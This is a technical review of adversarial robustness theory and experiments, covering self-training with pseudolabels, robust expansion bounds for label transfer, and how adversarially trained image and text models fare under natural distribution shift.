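The analysis starts with a simple case, two Gaussian clouds with centres μ and −μ. The classifier takes the sign of θ·x, where θ is the average of label times input over the training data. Let n₀ be the number of labels that brings its expected error down to at most a third, and let k = ε²√(d/n₀), where d is the dimension and ε is the permitted change per coordinate. With labelled data only, 4k·n₀ examples are enough to bring the robust error down to 0.1%, and no method can do this with fewer than roughly k·n₀/(8 log d). Self-training can do it with n₀ labels and 288k·n₀ unlabelled inputs, so when k is large it needs only a small fraction of the labels required with labelled data only.

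Self-training works even though up to a third of the pseudolabels may be wrong. The average of pseudolabel times input is a multiple of μ plus averaged noise. If a third of the pseudolabels are wrong, the multiple is ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓, so the μ term shrinks but still points in the right direction. With enough unlabelled inputs, the noise becomes small relative to this term, so the final classifier is far more accurate than the one that produced the pseudolabels. This happens without robust training because a linear classifier cannot fit each wrong pseudolabel individually.

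Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result in which a single labelled example is enough, provided that the clouds are far enough apart.

Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled web images to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10. For SVHN, they used the dataset's 531,000 extra images, with and without their labels. In the table, TRADES is an existing form of adversarial training with the same kind of loss. The last column is ordinary accuracy minus accuracy under attack, which is the share of images that the network gets right but not robustly.

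| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Right but not robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: TRADES, labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10: robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-10: standard self-training | 96.4% | 0% | 96.4% |
| SVHN: robust training, 73,000 labelled images | 94.7% | 75.3% | 19.4% |
| SVHN: robust self-training with the extra images | 97.1% | 86.0% | 11.1% |
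| SVHN: robust training with the extra labels too | 97.5% | 86.4% | 11.1% |

On SVHN, the unlabelled images helped almost as much as labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, most of the gain in accuracy under attack came with a gain in ordinary accuracy, and the share of images classified correctly but not robustly barely fell. The robust network is also 6.7 points less accurate on unchanged images than the network from standard self-training. A user who cares only about ordinary accuracy would choose the standard network, although no bound based on robustness to these changes could be informative about that network.

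*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) studies this loss of ordinary accuracy. On a regression problem, robust self-training has lower ordinary and robust error than robust training. The paper's explanation is that pseudolabels make the robust model imitate the more accurate standard model on many more inputs.

Uesato and colleagues ran similar experiments with far fewer labels. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, accuracy under attack was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, and giving those images their true labels would have raised it to 55.5%.

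They then deliberately made the pseudolabels less accurate. Accuracy under attack hardly changed as the pseudolabels' error rate rose from 7% to 23%, and even at a 48% error rate, accuracy under attack was 6.3 points above the best result from labelled images alone. Ordinary accuracy under standard training was much more sensitive, falling by about 0.78 points for each point of pseudolabel error. Their explanation is that the network mainly uses unlabelled images to learn to keep its answers stable, and it can learn this from wrong labels as well as right ones. So a large gain in accuracy under attack is weak evidence of label transfer.

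### Unlabelled inputs of a different kind

When Uesato and colleagues took the 32,000 unlabelled images from the web rather than from CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 54.1% to 48.6%. In a larger experiment with all the CIFAR-10 labels, increasing the number of web images from 200,000 to 500,000 reduced ordinary accuracy from 85.9% to 78.3%. They attribute this to the larger number of images that don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class. Carmon and colleagues used 500,000 images from the same source without such a loss, perhaps because they had trained their selection network to recognise images outside the ten classes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) also concludes that, in Gaussian models, unlabelled data from another domain improve robustness if they are similar to the labelled data and reduce it if they are too different.

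Saberi, Movasaghinia and colleagues (2023) consider both robust and ordinary losses in *Out-Of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization*. With m labelled examples of two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, the usual limit on the excess error is proportional to √(d/m), so halving it takes four times as many labels. They show that unlabelled examples from a slightly different distribution can reduce this error if the data form clusters that match the classes. However, this improves accuracy on the labelled distribution, whereas label transfer would have to improve accuracy on the unlabelled data themselves.

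Work on robustness in domain adaptation tests on the unlabelled domain, but it mostly aims to improve accuracy under attack. *DART* (2024) reports better robust accuracy than earlier methods on four benchmarks, but only competitive ordinary accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021), starting from an adversarially pretrained network raised average ordinary accuracy on six transfer tasks from 88.31% to 88.60%. Robustness from pretraining made almost no difference to label transfer on those tasks, although the baseline left little room for improvement on some of them.

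### Adversarial training on wrong pseudolabels

The clearest gains in ordinary accuracy come from gradual self-training, in which a classifier labels each stage of a slowly changing dataset for the next classifier to learn from. Shi and Liu (2023), in *Adversarial Self-Training Improves Robustness and Generalization for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replace ordinary training at each stage with adversarial training on the pseudolabels. They used the rotating digits and the school portraits of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, with 21 intermediate stages for the digits. These are the results on the most strongly rotated digits:

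| Training on the pseudolabels | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard at every stage | 90.06% | 6.00% |
| Adversarial from the start | 90.59% | 83.54% |
| Adversarial from stage 9 on | 96.66% | 88.86% |
| Adversarial from stage 9 on, fewer images discarded | 97.15% | 90.44% |

At each stage the method discards the images the classifier is least confident about, 10% in the first three rows and 5% in the last. Standard training with true labels at every stage reached 98.44%, so the best adversarial version closed most of the gap. On the portraits, accuracy rose from 82.03% to 84.76% with adversarial training throughout, and to 86.04% with the best settings. The researchers used labelled images from the final stage to choose the starting stage, which a user without such labels could not do. On the digits, nearly all the gain depends on that choice.

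A controlled comparison suggests why the starting stage matters. At each stage, the researchers trained one network normally and another adversarially on the same pseudolabels. The adversarial network was more accurate at every stage except the first two, where almost all the labels were right. Adversarial training seems to reduce accuracy slightly when the labels are correct and improve it when some are wrong.

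Shi and Liu explain the gain with two overlapping bell curves on a line, one for each class, centred at −m and m. The best threshold between the classes is 0, where there are few points, but the previous classifier's threshold was w, so most of the points between 0 and w have a wrong pseudolabel. Standard training reproduces w because w fits the pseudolabels perfectly. Adversarial training that allows changes of up to ε counts a point as a failure if such a change can push it across the threshold. For any threshold b within ε of w, the failures are exactly the points between b − ε and b + ε. The best b therefore has the fewest points within ε of it, which makes it the one closest to 0. If w = 0.3 and ε = 0.2, the threshold moves to 0.1, and a second round on the same data would move it to 0.

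This is the simplest form of pseudolabel correction. It works because the points are sparse between the classes, and it would go wrong if one class contained an even sparser region. The example also shows why training corrects a few wrong labels in a dense region but would not move a boundary that starts on the far side of a whole cluster.

Their general error bound adds one term per stage, whereas Kumar and colleagues' bound multiplies. Each term includes how much even the best robust classifier must disagree with the previous classifier's pseudolabels, so the sum is small only if a robust classifier can nearly match the pseudolabels at every stage.

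### What expansion costs

Within-class expansion makes robustness informative, but it also makes robustness hard to achieve. If a classifier is wrong on a share e of a class, with e at most one half, those mistakes have neighbours that make up at least another (h − 1)e. The classifier is right on these neighbours but not robust, so

ρ ≥ (h − 1)e.

This is the earlier argument read backwards.

In Wei and colleagues' Gaussian example, neighbours are up to one standard deviation apart. If a classifier gets 1% of a class wrong, the neighbourhood of those mistakes covers at least 9.2% of the class, so at least 8.2% of the inputs are correct but not robust. With h = 1.5, the limit hρ/(h − 1) is therefore at least about 25%, even though the classifier is 99% accurate. To be robust on 98% of the class, it would need an error of at most about 0.12%.

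Larger changes make this much worse. If the permitted change is three standard deviations, the same 1% of mistakes leaves at least 74% of the class classified correctly but not robustly. In 3,072 dimensions, three standard deviations is only about 5% of a typical point's distance from the centre. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional distributions, nearly every point is close to any set that holds a noticeable share of the total probability.

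Several researchers have used this kind of argument to show that some vulnerability is unavoidable. Carmon and colleagues cite a high-dimensional model by Gilmer and colleagues (2018) in which any non-zero error implies a lack of robustness. Zhai and colleagues cite a proof by Fawzi and colleagues (2018) that, under that paper's assumptions about the data, every classifier has adversarial examples.

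These results are compatible with a classifier that is both accurate and robust. They limit robustness only in proportion to the mistakes the classifier still makes, and a wide gap between classes can make those negligible. In Carmon and colleagues' Gaussian model, the permitted changes can move a point at most half the distance from the centre of its class to the best boundary. If that distance is ten standard deviations, the best classifier has a robust error of at most about 3 in 10 million. Each class is as concentrated as before, but hardly any of its points are close enough to the boundary for a permitted change to cause a mistake.

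The limit also doesn't apply to data that isn't concentrated. If a class consists of small pieces that are far apart, a classifier can be wrong on one entire piece and still be robust everywhere. This doesn't help label transfer, because expansion fails in the same case.

For CIFAR-10, the results in the table above show that concentration explains only part of the usual fragility. The robustly self-trained network is wrong on 10.3% of unchanged test images and on 37.5% under attack. So there is a set of mistakes with 10.3% of the images whose neighbourhood, as far as the attacks could find, holds only 37.5% of them. Any smaller set inside it has no more neighbours than that. The standard network is wrong on just 3.6% of unchanged images, yet attacks succeed on all of them. Concentration at this distance could force failure on at most about 37.5%, and the rest must come from where the standard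 network puts its mistakes. (Stronger attacks might raise the 37.5% somewhat.)

Applying the transfer bounds also requires an upper limit on ρ. Attacks give only a lower limit, because an attack can fail even when a harmful change exists. For example, the best network of Uesato and colleagues kept 63.65% accuracy under one attack but 56.30% under a stronger one.

Randomised smoothing gives an upper limit on ρ, which is what a transfer bound needs. It classifies many copies of an input with random noise added, takes the most common answer, and uses the vote to calculate a distance within which that answer cannot change. With this method and their unlabelled images, Carmon and colleagues guaranteed correct answers on 63.8% of CIFAR-10 test images under any change of up to 2 brightness steps, so ρ is at most 36.2% there. Calculating the distance does not require the true label, so the same method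 would work in an uncovered region. But a transfer bound with ρ = 0.362 could not guarantee an error below 36.2%, though the smoothed network's actual error was 19.3%.

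## Classifiers that are robust only on average

A theory that requires worst-case robustness leaves out many of the cases it is supposed to explain. Theorem B.3 gives no useful limit on the error of an accurate classifier that attacks can nearly always fool, such as the standard self-trained network in Carmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. Labels also transfer without adversarial training, as they did to the student in the film-review experiment.

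Lang and colleagues therefore prove versions of their theorems based on random neighbours instead of the worst one. These versions can apply even if every input has an adversarial example, but they require the data to satisfy a stronger kind of expansion.

### Most neighbours instead of all

The quantity r(f, x) is the probability that f labels x differently from a random neighbour, drawn in proportion to how common it is. The classifier is η-robust at x if r(f, x) ≤ η. At η = 0 this is adversarial robustness. At η = 0.1, neighbours with a total probability of up to 0.1 may get a different label from x.

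Let γ be the average of r(f, x) over the uncovered inputs of a class. If a share p of those inputs have r(f, x) above η, they alone contribute at least pη to the average, so pη ≤ γ and

p ≤ γ/η.

If f gives a random neighbour a different label 1% of the time on average (γ = 0.01), then by Markov's inequality f fails to be 0.1-robust on at most 10% of inputs.

The true share can be much smaller. If every review has exactly one bad paraphrase among 100 equally common ones, γ is again 0.01, but f is 0.1-robust everywhere. The ρ of f is 1, so the worst-case theorems give no information about f.

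### Many neighbours but few strong links

A small example shows why we can't simply replace ρ with γ/η in Theorem B.3.

Suppose there are 10,000 covered and 10,000 uncovered positive reviews, all equally common, and every pseudolabel is right. Let U be a group of 1,000 uncovered reviews. Each review in U has 100 neighbours, all covered. It shares 99 of them with every other review in U and the last one with none.

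| Covered neighbours of U | Number | Links to U | Share of links | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by the whole group | 99 | 99,000 | 99% | Wrong |
| Linked to one review each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | Right |

U makes up 10% of the uncovered reviews, and its neighbours make up 11% of the covered ones, so U satisfies ordinary expansion with c = 1. Suppose a classifier is wrong on all of U and on the 99 shared neighbours, and right on everything else. For each review in U, it gives a different label to one neighbour in 100. If the classifier is fully robust on the other 9,000 uncovered reviews, it is 0.01-robust on the whole uncovered class.

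It disagrees with only 99 of the 10,000 pseudolabels, or 0.99%. Simply substituting η-robustness into Theorem B.3 would limit the classifier's error to about 1% (if q is no larger than that), but its actual error is 10%. The classifier can break the links to the 1,000 neighbours that made U look well connected and still be η-robust. The original theorem gives a valid limit of 11% because it counts every review in U as a failure of robustness.

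### Weighing the links

To repair the argument, Lang and colleagues use a condition called robust expansion, which comes from work on random walks and graph partitioning. They first turn the population into a weighted graph, the example graph. Every possible input is a node, and two neighbours x and x′ have a link of weight

w(x, x′) = P(x) · P(x′).

Inputs that aren't neighbours have no link. For two groups V and U, w(V, U) is the total weight of the links between them.

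The η-robust neighbourhood size of U in a region A is

P_{1−η}(U, A) = the smallest value of P(V | A) over all sets V with w(V, U) ≥ (1 − η) · w(N(U), U).

In other words, an opponent may delete neighbours of U as long as those that remain carry at least 1 − η of U's link weight, and tries to leave as little of A as possible. Robust expansion from the uncovered reviews to G, the correctly labelled covered ones, requires

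P_{1−η}(U, G) > c · P(U | T₁)

for every group U that holds more than a share q of T₁ and consists of the η-robust mistakes of some classifier in the family. At η = 0 the opponent can delete nothing, and the condition is ordinary expansion.

The group in the table fails this test badly. At η = 0.01 the opponent can delete all 1,000 weakly linked neighbours, leaving 99, or 0.99% of G. Since U is 10% of the uncovered reviews, c has to be below 0.099, whereas it could be 1 under ordinary expansion.

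Lemma B.2 connects this condition to the classifier. Call a link good if f gives both ends the same label, and bad otherwise.

1. Take any review x′ in U. Because f is η-robust there, bad links carry at most a share η of the link weight at x′.
2. Adding up over all of U, bad links carry at most a share η of the group's total link weight.
3. The neighbours that U reaches by at least one good link therefore carry at least 1 − η of that weight. Call this set Ñ(U).

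So Ñ(U) is one of the sets V that the opponent could have left, and its share of G is at least P_{1−η}(U, G). If P(U | T₁) > q, that share exceeds c · P(U | T₁).

From here the one-step proof works as before, with Ñ(U) in place of N(U), and gives

err(f, y | T₁) ≤ γ/η + max(q, d/(c(1 − α))).

For the classifier in the table, the share of inputs that are not 0.01-robust is zero, so the first term is zero. With c at about 0.099, the second term is 0.0099/0.099 = 10%, which equals the classifier's error.

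By Theorem 4.3, the same substitution works in the other main theorems. In Theorem 4.2, which also uses links to B, the wrongly labelled covered reviews, the robustness term becomes (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) · γ/η. With α = 0.2 and γ/η = 0.1, this term adds 0.13 to the error limit. For pseudolabel correction, the term is (2α/(1 − 2α)) · γ/η, with γ now averaged over the covered inputs. Lang and colleagues also extend a form of Wei and colleagues' correction theorem in this way. Its multiplier is 2, which is larger than 2α/(1 − 2α) whenever α is below one third. At α = 0.1, for example, 2α/(1 − 2α) is 0.25.

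### The choice of η

The value of η is chosen for the proof rather than set by training, and the bound holds for any value at which the data satisfy robust expansion. A larger η makes γ/η smaller, because more inputs count as robust, but it also lets the opponent delete more links, which lowers c.

The size of this effect depends on how much of a group's link weight goes to G in the first place. Call that share g, and suppose the weight is spread evenly over the group's neighbours in G. The opponent will delete only neighbours in G, since deleting others doesn't help, and can delete a share η/g of them. This reduces the expansion factor from c to

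c(1 − η/g).

The table uses the earlier clean example (c = 0.5, d = 0.03, α = 0, q = 0.01) with γ = 0.01 and g = 0.5 for every large group.

| η | Limit on inputs that are not η-robust | Expansion factor left | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50% | 0.48 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.40 | 17.5% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.30 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 3.3% | 0.20 | 18% |
| 0.4 | 2.5% | 0.10 | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0 | none |

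The last row matters most for weak supervision. Once η reaches g, the opponent can delete every link to G, and the guarantee no longer holds. In the film-review data, the rule covers about 4% of the positive reviews and labels about two thirds of those correctly, so G is about 2.7% of the class. If paraphrases are spread over the class in proportion to how common each review is, g is also about 0.027, and η must be smaller. An average disagreement of 1% would then allow more than 37% of the reviews to fail. To restore the 15% limit with the other values in the table unchanged, γ would have to be about 0.05%.

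A better proof could not remove this limitation, because the guarantee would be false for some classifiers that are robust only on average. Suppose the bag-of-words classifier that copies the rule labels every uncovered review negative. Its answer on an uncovered positive review changes only when a paraphrase adds the word "incredible", and such paraphrases carry 2.7% of the review's link weight. At η = 0.1 this classifier has zero training disagreement and counts as robust on every uncovered positive review, but it is wrong on all of those reviews.

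(Theorem 4.2 is more demanding still. It needs robust expansion to B as well, and B is only about 1.3% of the positive reviews.)

One remedy is to redefine the neighbourhood to exclude paraphrases that stay within the covered or uncovered region. The one-step proof doesn't need them, because it uses only links between the two regions. All of an uncovered review's link weight then goes to covered reviews, which makes g much larger. The average γ is now taken over paraphrases that insert one of the rule's words, the changes most likely to alter the answer of a student trained on that rule. For example, the copying classifier now changes its answer on every link to G.

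Small pixel changes raise a similar problem. In Wei and colleagues' Gaussian example with 3,072 dimensions, a classifier could be right on one side of a flat cut through the centre of the class and wrong on the other. A change of one standard deviation aimed at the cut alters its answer on 68% of the class. A random change of the same length is spread over all the dimensions, so it typically moves a point only about 1/55 of a standard deviation towards or away from the cut, and it alters the answer about 0.6% of the time. This classifier therefore has γ ≈ 0.006 and is 0.1-robust on about 98% of the class, even though it is wrong on half of the class.

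Average-case robustness is easy to achieve here but provides almost no evidence of accuracy. Relaxing the requirement to average-case robustness helps only if groups of inputs have many strong links to the rest of their class. Paraphrases or augmentations may provide such links more readily than small random changes to pixels.

### Later uses of the condition

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) uses robust expansion to explain which data help a strong student learn from a weak teacher. Both models can use easy patterns, but only the student can use hard ones. Some inputs have only an easy pattern, some have only a hard pattern, and "overlap" inputs have both. The teacher labels overlap inputs fairly reliably, so the student can learn the hard pattern from them and apply it to the hard-only inputs.

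Their main assumption is robust expansion from the correctly labelled overlap inputs to the wrongly labelled hard-only ones. If ε is the teacher's error rate on the hard-only inputs of a class, the student's error there is at most

d_hard + ε − 2cε(1 − d_overlap − ρ_η).

Here d_hard is the student's disagreement with the teacher on hard-only inputs. On correctly labelled overlap inputs, d_overlap is the student's disagreement with the teacher and ρ_η is the share at which the student is not η-robust. With ε = d_hard = 0.4, d_overlap = 0.05, ρ_η = 0.1 and c = 0.8, the limit is 0.26, compared with the teacher's 0.4. At c = 0.5 the limit is 0.46, so improvement is not guaranteed. This result concerns pseudolabel correction, because the hard-only inputs do have pseudolabels, however unreliable. Shin and colleagues give a separate result for uncovered inputs. In their experiments, improvement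 over the teacher correlated with the density of overlap inputs, which supports the general picture but does not measure c.

Other applications still use the older conditions. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* states the bounds under ordinary expansion for language models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* calculates an upper limit of 0.32 for the error on covered cell images, where the observed error was 0.17. It counts an input as robust only if r(f, x) = 0.

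*DC-W2S* (2026) studies generalization from a finite sample to the population for models that score individual reasoning steps. It concludes that restricting training to "pointwise η-robust" models adds no complexity penalty to a bound on their robust error. This result helps with sample size, but it doesn't establish that the data satisfy the expansion condition.

### Is the average condition met?

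Theorem 4.3 shows that worst-case robustness is sufficient but not necessary for a guarantee of label transfer. It doesn't show that training on S produces a classifier with a small γ on T. Lang and colleagues call the average condition much more natural than adversarial robustness, and they point out that successful weak supervision rarely involves adversarial training. That is a reason to want a theory that doesn't require worst-case robustness, but only indirect evidence that real students satisfy the average condition. Attacks don't show whether students satisfy it either, since a successful attack on every image shows only that each image has at least one bad neighbour.

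In principle, γ is much easier to measure than ρ because it doesn't require finding the worst neighbour. If someone draws 10,000 uncovered reviews, takes one random neighbour of each, and finds 100 changes of label, γ is about 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. Drawing several neighbours per review would also allow a direct estimate of how many reviews fail at a given η, without the loss from Markov's inequality.

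Neighbours are hard to sample correctly because the definition of r(f, x) requires them to appear as often as they do in the population. A paraphrase model may produce them at different rates, for example by favouring bland wording that seldom changes a classifier's answer. Adding random noise to a photograph doesn't produce a random member of the population of photographs.

Lang and colleagues did not report γ for their film-review students or measure robust expansion on the film reviews, so their experiment leaves open whether the average-case theorems apply to those students.

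## Adversarially trained models under natural distribution shift

Training a classifier to be robust in a region that the labelled data doesn't cover requires unlabelled inputs from that region, and there may be none at training time. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner after engineers have finished its classifier, or a car may be driven in fog for the first time. Adversarial training can then use only labelled inputs from the original distribution.

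If labels carry over to new inputs through robustness, adversarial training should help in only two situations. In the first, the new input is one permitted change away from an old input on which the classifier is both correct and robust. In the second, the new input is further away but is linked to the labelled inputs by many small changes. The classifier must then also be robust at the new inputs, which its training did nothing to ensure.

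Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, prove a version of the one-step case. Suppose that the worst change of size up to 2r alters the loss on a training input by at most ε on average. Take any new population that one could produce by moving each input of the old one by at most r. With probability at least 1 − θ, the highest expected loss on such a population differs from the training loss by at most

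ε + M · √( ((2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · log 2 + 2 log(1/θ)) / n ),

where M is the largest possible loss, n the number of training examples, d the number of pixel values and D the largest total difference between two inputs. The second term makes the bound useless for images. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values and changes of 8 brightness steps, n would have to be a number with millions of digits. The first term captures the useful idea, but it covers only nearby shifts. Yi and colleagues themselves rule out ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, because most of the pixels differ from those of a photograph.

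### Noise, blur and fog

Corruptions are the most favourable case for adversarial training, because each corrupted image is an altered copy of an ordinary one. Yi and colleagues trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on copies with 15 kinds of corruption. One form of adversarial training limited the total size of a change (the square root of the summed squares), and the other limited the change to each pixel value. These are some of the accuracies at the strongest level of corruption:

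| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial, total limit | Adversarial, per-pixel limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.8% | 94.9% | 93.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 34.8% | 70.4% | 80.2% |
| Glass blur | 49.0% | 71.3% | 77.1% |
| JPEG compression | 75.8% | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| Fog | 67.0% | 51.1% | 41.0% |
| Changed contrast | 36.8% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Average of all 15 | 57.8% | 71.0% | 73.8% |

The gain on noise is very large, even though visible noise presumably changes an image by more than the training allowed. The reason may be that noise is random, and in 3,072 dimensions very little of it points towards the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat and lies just beyond the distance allowed in training, random noise 20 times that long crosses it only about 0.3% of the time. A model that is robust to small worst-case changes therefore also resists much larger random ones.

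Fog and contrast changes are different. Yi and colleagues suspect that they rescale the adversarial perturbation, and this would hurt accuracy. If contrast fell to a fifth, for example, two regions that differed by 40 brightness steps would differ by only 8, a difference that a network trained with the usual limit has learned to ignore. In the theory's terms, the corruption would have moved the classes so close together that they were no longer separated at the trained radius.

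In the same experiments, accuracy on corrupted images rose as the permitted change grew, then fell once the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighed the gain in robustness.

The evidence on ImageNet conflicts. Yi and colleagues report that adversarial training with the total limit raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 15.0% to 36.3%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 74%. But *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) compared twenty adversarially trained ResNets with standard ones and found that accuracy on corrupted images was a roughly constant fraction of accuracy on clean images. In Yi and colleagues' results, that fraction more than doubles, from 0.20 to 0.49. Their standard network may be an unusually weak baseline, since brightness changes alone reduce its accuracy from 74% to 34%, whereas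 on CIFAR-10 even the strongest brightness change lowered accuracy by only about 4 points.

Adversarial training helps against most corruptions of small images, but it is unclear whether it does so on ImageNet. Other methods can produce similar gains. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared networks on a mixture of corrupted and newly collected CIFAR-10 images. The most accurate was CARD-Deck, at 83.5%, but adversarial attacks reduced its accuracy to 1% even on the original test images.

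### New photographs and video frames

Comparing accuracy on new data can be misleading, because a network that is better on the old data is usually better on the new data too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore use two measures. Let β(a) be the accuracy on the new data that one would expect from a standard network with accuracy a on the old data. Then

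effective robustness = accuracy on new data − β(accuracy on old data),

relative robustness = accuracy on new data − accuracy on new data of the same network without the intervention.

An intervention is useful if effective robustness and relative robustness are both positive. If a network loses 10 points of accuracy on the old data and 7 on the new, where the trend predicted a loss of 10, its effective robustness is +3 but its relative robustness is −7, and its user would have been better off with the original network, which is more accurate on both datasets.

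Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet networks, 86 of which included some intervention meant to improve robustness. One of their test sets was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected to reproduce the original test set. Among the non-standard networks, the correlation between robustness to pixel attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05. This near-zero correlation fits the theory, since the small pixel changes in these attacks hardly ever link two different photographs.

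Video comes closer to the theory's conditions. Two datasets contain short runs of frames that look alike to people, and a network gets credit for a run only if it classifies the worst frame correctly. Adversarially trained networks had average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on these datasets, so training against artificial pixel changes made them more stable under small natural ones. However, the average relative robustness of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks was −8.5 and −0.7 points. Their accuracy fell less from the middle frame to the worst frame, but it started so much lower that the standard networks were still more accurate on the worst frame.

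Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only intervention that helped across several natural shifts, though not reliably. At best it reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and one network trained on 300 million images showed no benefit. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) similarly found, across 55 ImageNet networks, that pretraining on more data or without labels improved robustness to natural shifts. For a given architecture, however, it found a trade-off between natural and adversarial robustness.

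### Styles and backgrounds

The result for changes of style fits the theory worst. On ImageNet-R, which Yi and colleagues had excluded from their guarantee, Taori and colleagues found that one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, meaning it was more accurate on the paintings and cartoons than the same network without adversarial training. AdvProp, another method that trains on adversarial examples, reached 57.8%, the highest accuracy of any network without extra data.

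The pixel version of the argument cannot account for this, because no series of tiny pixel changes covered by the training leads from a photograph of a dog to a cartoon of one. Another explanation is that adversarial training changes which features a network uses. Salman and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Engstrom and colleagues that it stops networks from using signals that people ignore, so the features they still use are closer to the ones people use. If people recognise a cartoon dog by its outline, a network that relies on outlines would recognise it too.

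Adversarial training has produced small gains on text from a new source. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT while adding adversarial changes to its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words. This raised accuracy from 90.1% to 91.5% when they trained on short reviews by film critics and tested on long reviews by ordinary viewers, and from 87.0% to 88.5% when they swapped the two sets. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it raised accuracy from 82.5% to 84.1% when they trained on telephone conversations and tested on letters. But on one of four tests of sentence similarity, it made the results on new text slightly worse. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, recommends adversarial training for generalisation to new data. Its example for language models is FreeLB, which also perturbs inputs during training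 and improves generalisation in most scenarios, but this claim is not specific to natural shift.

Adversarial training does harm when backgrounds change. Moayeri and colleagues tested their networks on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The adversarially trained networks lost a larger fraction of their ImageNet accuracy than the standard ones.

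ObjectNet changes several things at once, so the researchers also tested images with swapped backgrounds. They compared accuracy when the new background came from another image of the same class with accuracy when it came from a random image. Nine of the ten networks trained with a total limit, and five of the ten trained with a per-pixel limit, lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than the standard networks did. The relative loss was 18.9% for a ResNet-50 trained against large changes and 9.7% for the standard one.

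A second experiment used images of land birds and water birds. The researchers trained only the last layer of each network, on images in which 95% of the birds appeared against a matching background. Accuracy differed more between matching and mismatched backgrounds than it did for the standard network in all ten networks adversarially trained with a limit on the total perturbation, and in six of the ten trained with a per-pixel limit.

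Their explanation starts from a linear model that predicts a number from several Gaussian features with weights θ. If σ² is its ordinary squared error, they prove that its expected squared error under attack is

(1 − 2/π) · σ² + (√(2/π) · σ + ε · ‖θ‖)²,

where ε is the permitted change and ‖θ‖ is a measure of the size of the weights that depends on the type of limit. Adversarial training thus favours small weights. For a total limit, ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector.

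Suppose an object feature and a background feature always have the same value in the training data. A model with weight 1 on the object then makes the same predictions as a model with weight ½ on each feature. But their weight vectors have lengths 1 and 0.71, so an attacker can move the second model's prediction 29% less, and adversarial training favors that model. If new data reverse the relation between object and background, the two features' contributions cancel and the second model always predicts zero.

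For a per-pixel limit, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both models, so using the background brings no advantage unless the background feature is on a larger scale. If its values are three times those of the object feature, a weight of ⅓ on the background alone gives the same predictions and cuts the effect of an attack to a third. This may be why the per-pixel networks gave mixed results.

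In a converse experiment, the researchers tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green so that the tint partly predicted the class, then trained ordinary networks on them. The stronger the link between tint and class, the more accurate the networks were under attack on test images with the same link. So a network can become more robust by using a feature unrelated to the object.

Moayeri and colleagues mention X-ray classifiers that rely on hospital-specific markings and fail at other hospitals. They did not test medical images, but by their account adversarial training could increase this reliance, since a large, bright marking is hard to alter when each pixel can change only slightly.

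These data lack what the theory calls cross-set expansion, because no small pixel change moves a land bird from a forest to a lake. A classifier can therefore be robust and fit the labels but still misclassify land birds on lakes. The linear example shows that adversarial training can even favour such a classifier.

### New kinds of object and new labels

A class may also come to include new kinds of object, such as breeds of dog that are missing from the labelled data. Pixel changes don't connect one breed to another, so the theory does not predict a gain. The benchmarks of Taori and colleagues and of Li and colleagues do not isolate this shift. Cai and colleagues' ENTITY-30 experiment did, but it used unlabelled images of the new subclasses and heavy augmentation, so it is weak evidence about adversarial training on the old subclasses.

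Robust networks are useful for new kinds of object if labelled examples are available. Salman and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, froze them, and trained a linear classifier on their features for each of 12 other tasks. The best robust network reached 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 81.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.3% and 60.1% for the standard network. When the researchers retrained all the weights, the advantage shrank to 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100.

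The experiment shows that robust features make the new classes easier to separate once there are labels for them. It doesn't show label transfer, because each new task came with its own labelled training images, and these covered the same kind of images as the test set. The researchers also replaced the network's final layer, so the result didn't depend on whether the ImageNet classifier's own answers on the new images were right.

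The best size of permitted change varied widely between tasks. It was 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, measured as a total size, but about ten times smaller for most of the others. Salman and colleagues suggest that networks do worse on tasks that depend on fine details when training makes them ignore those details. To check this, they removed fine detail from every dataset by shrinking the images to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging them again. The curves relating accuracy to robustness then became much more similar across datasets.

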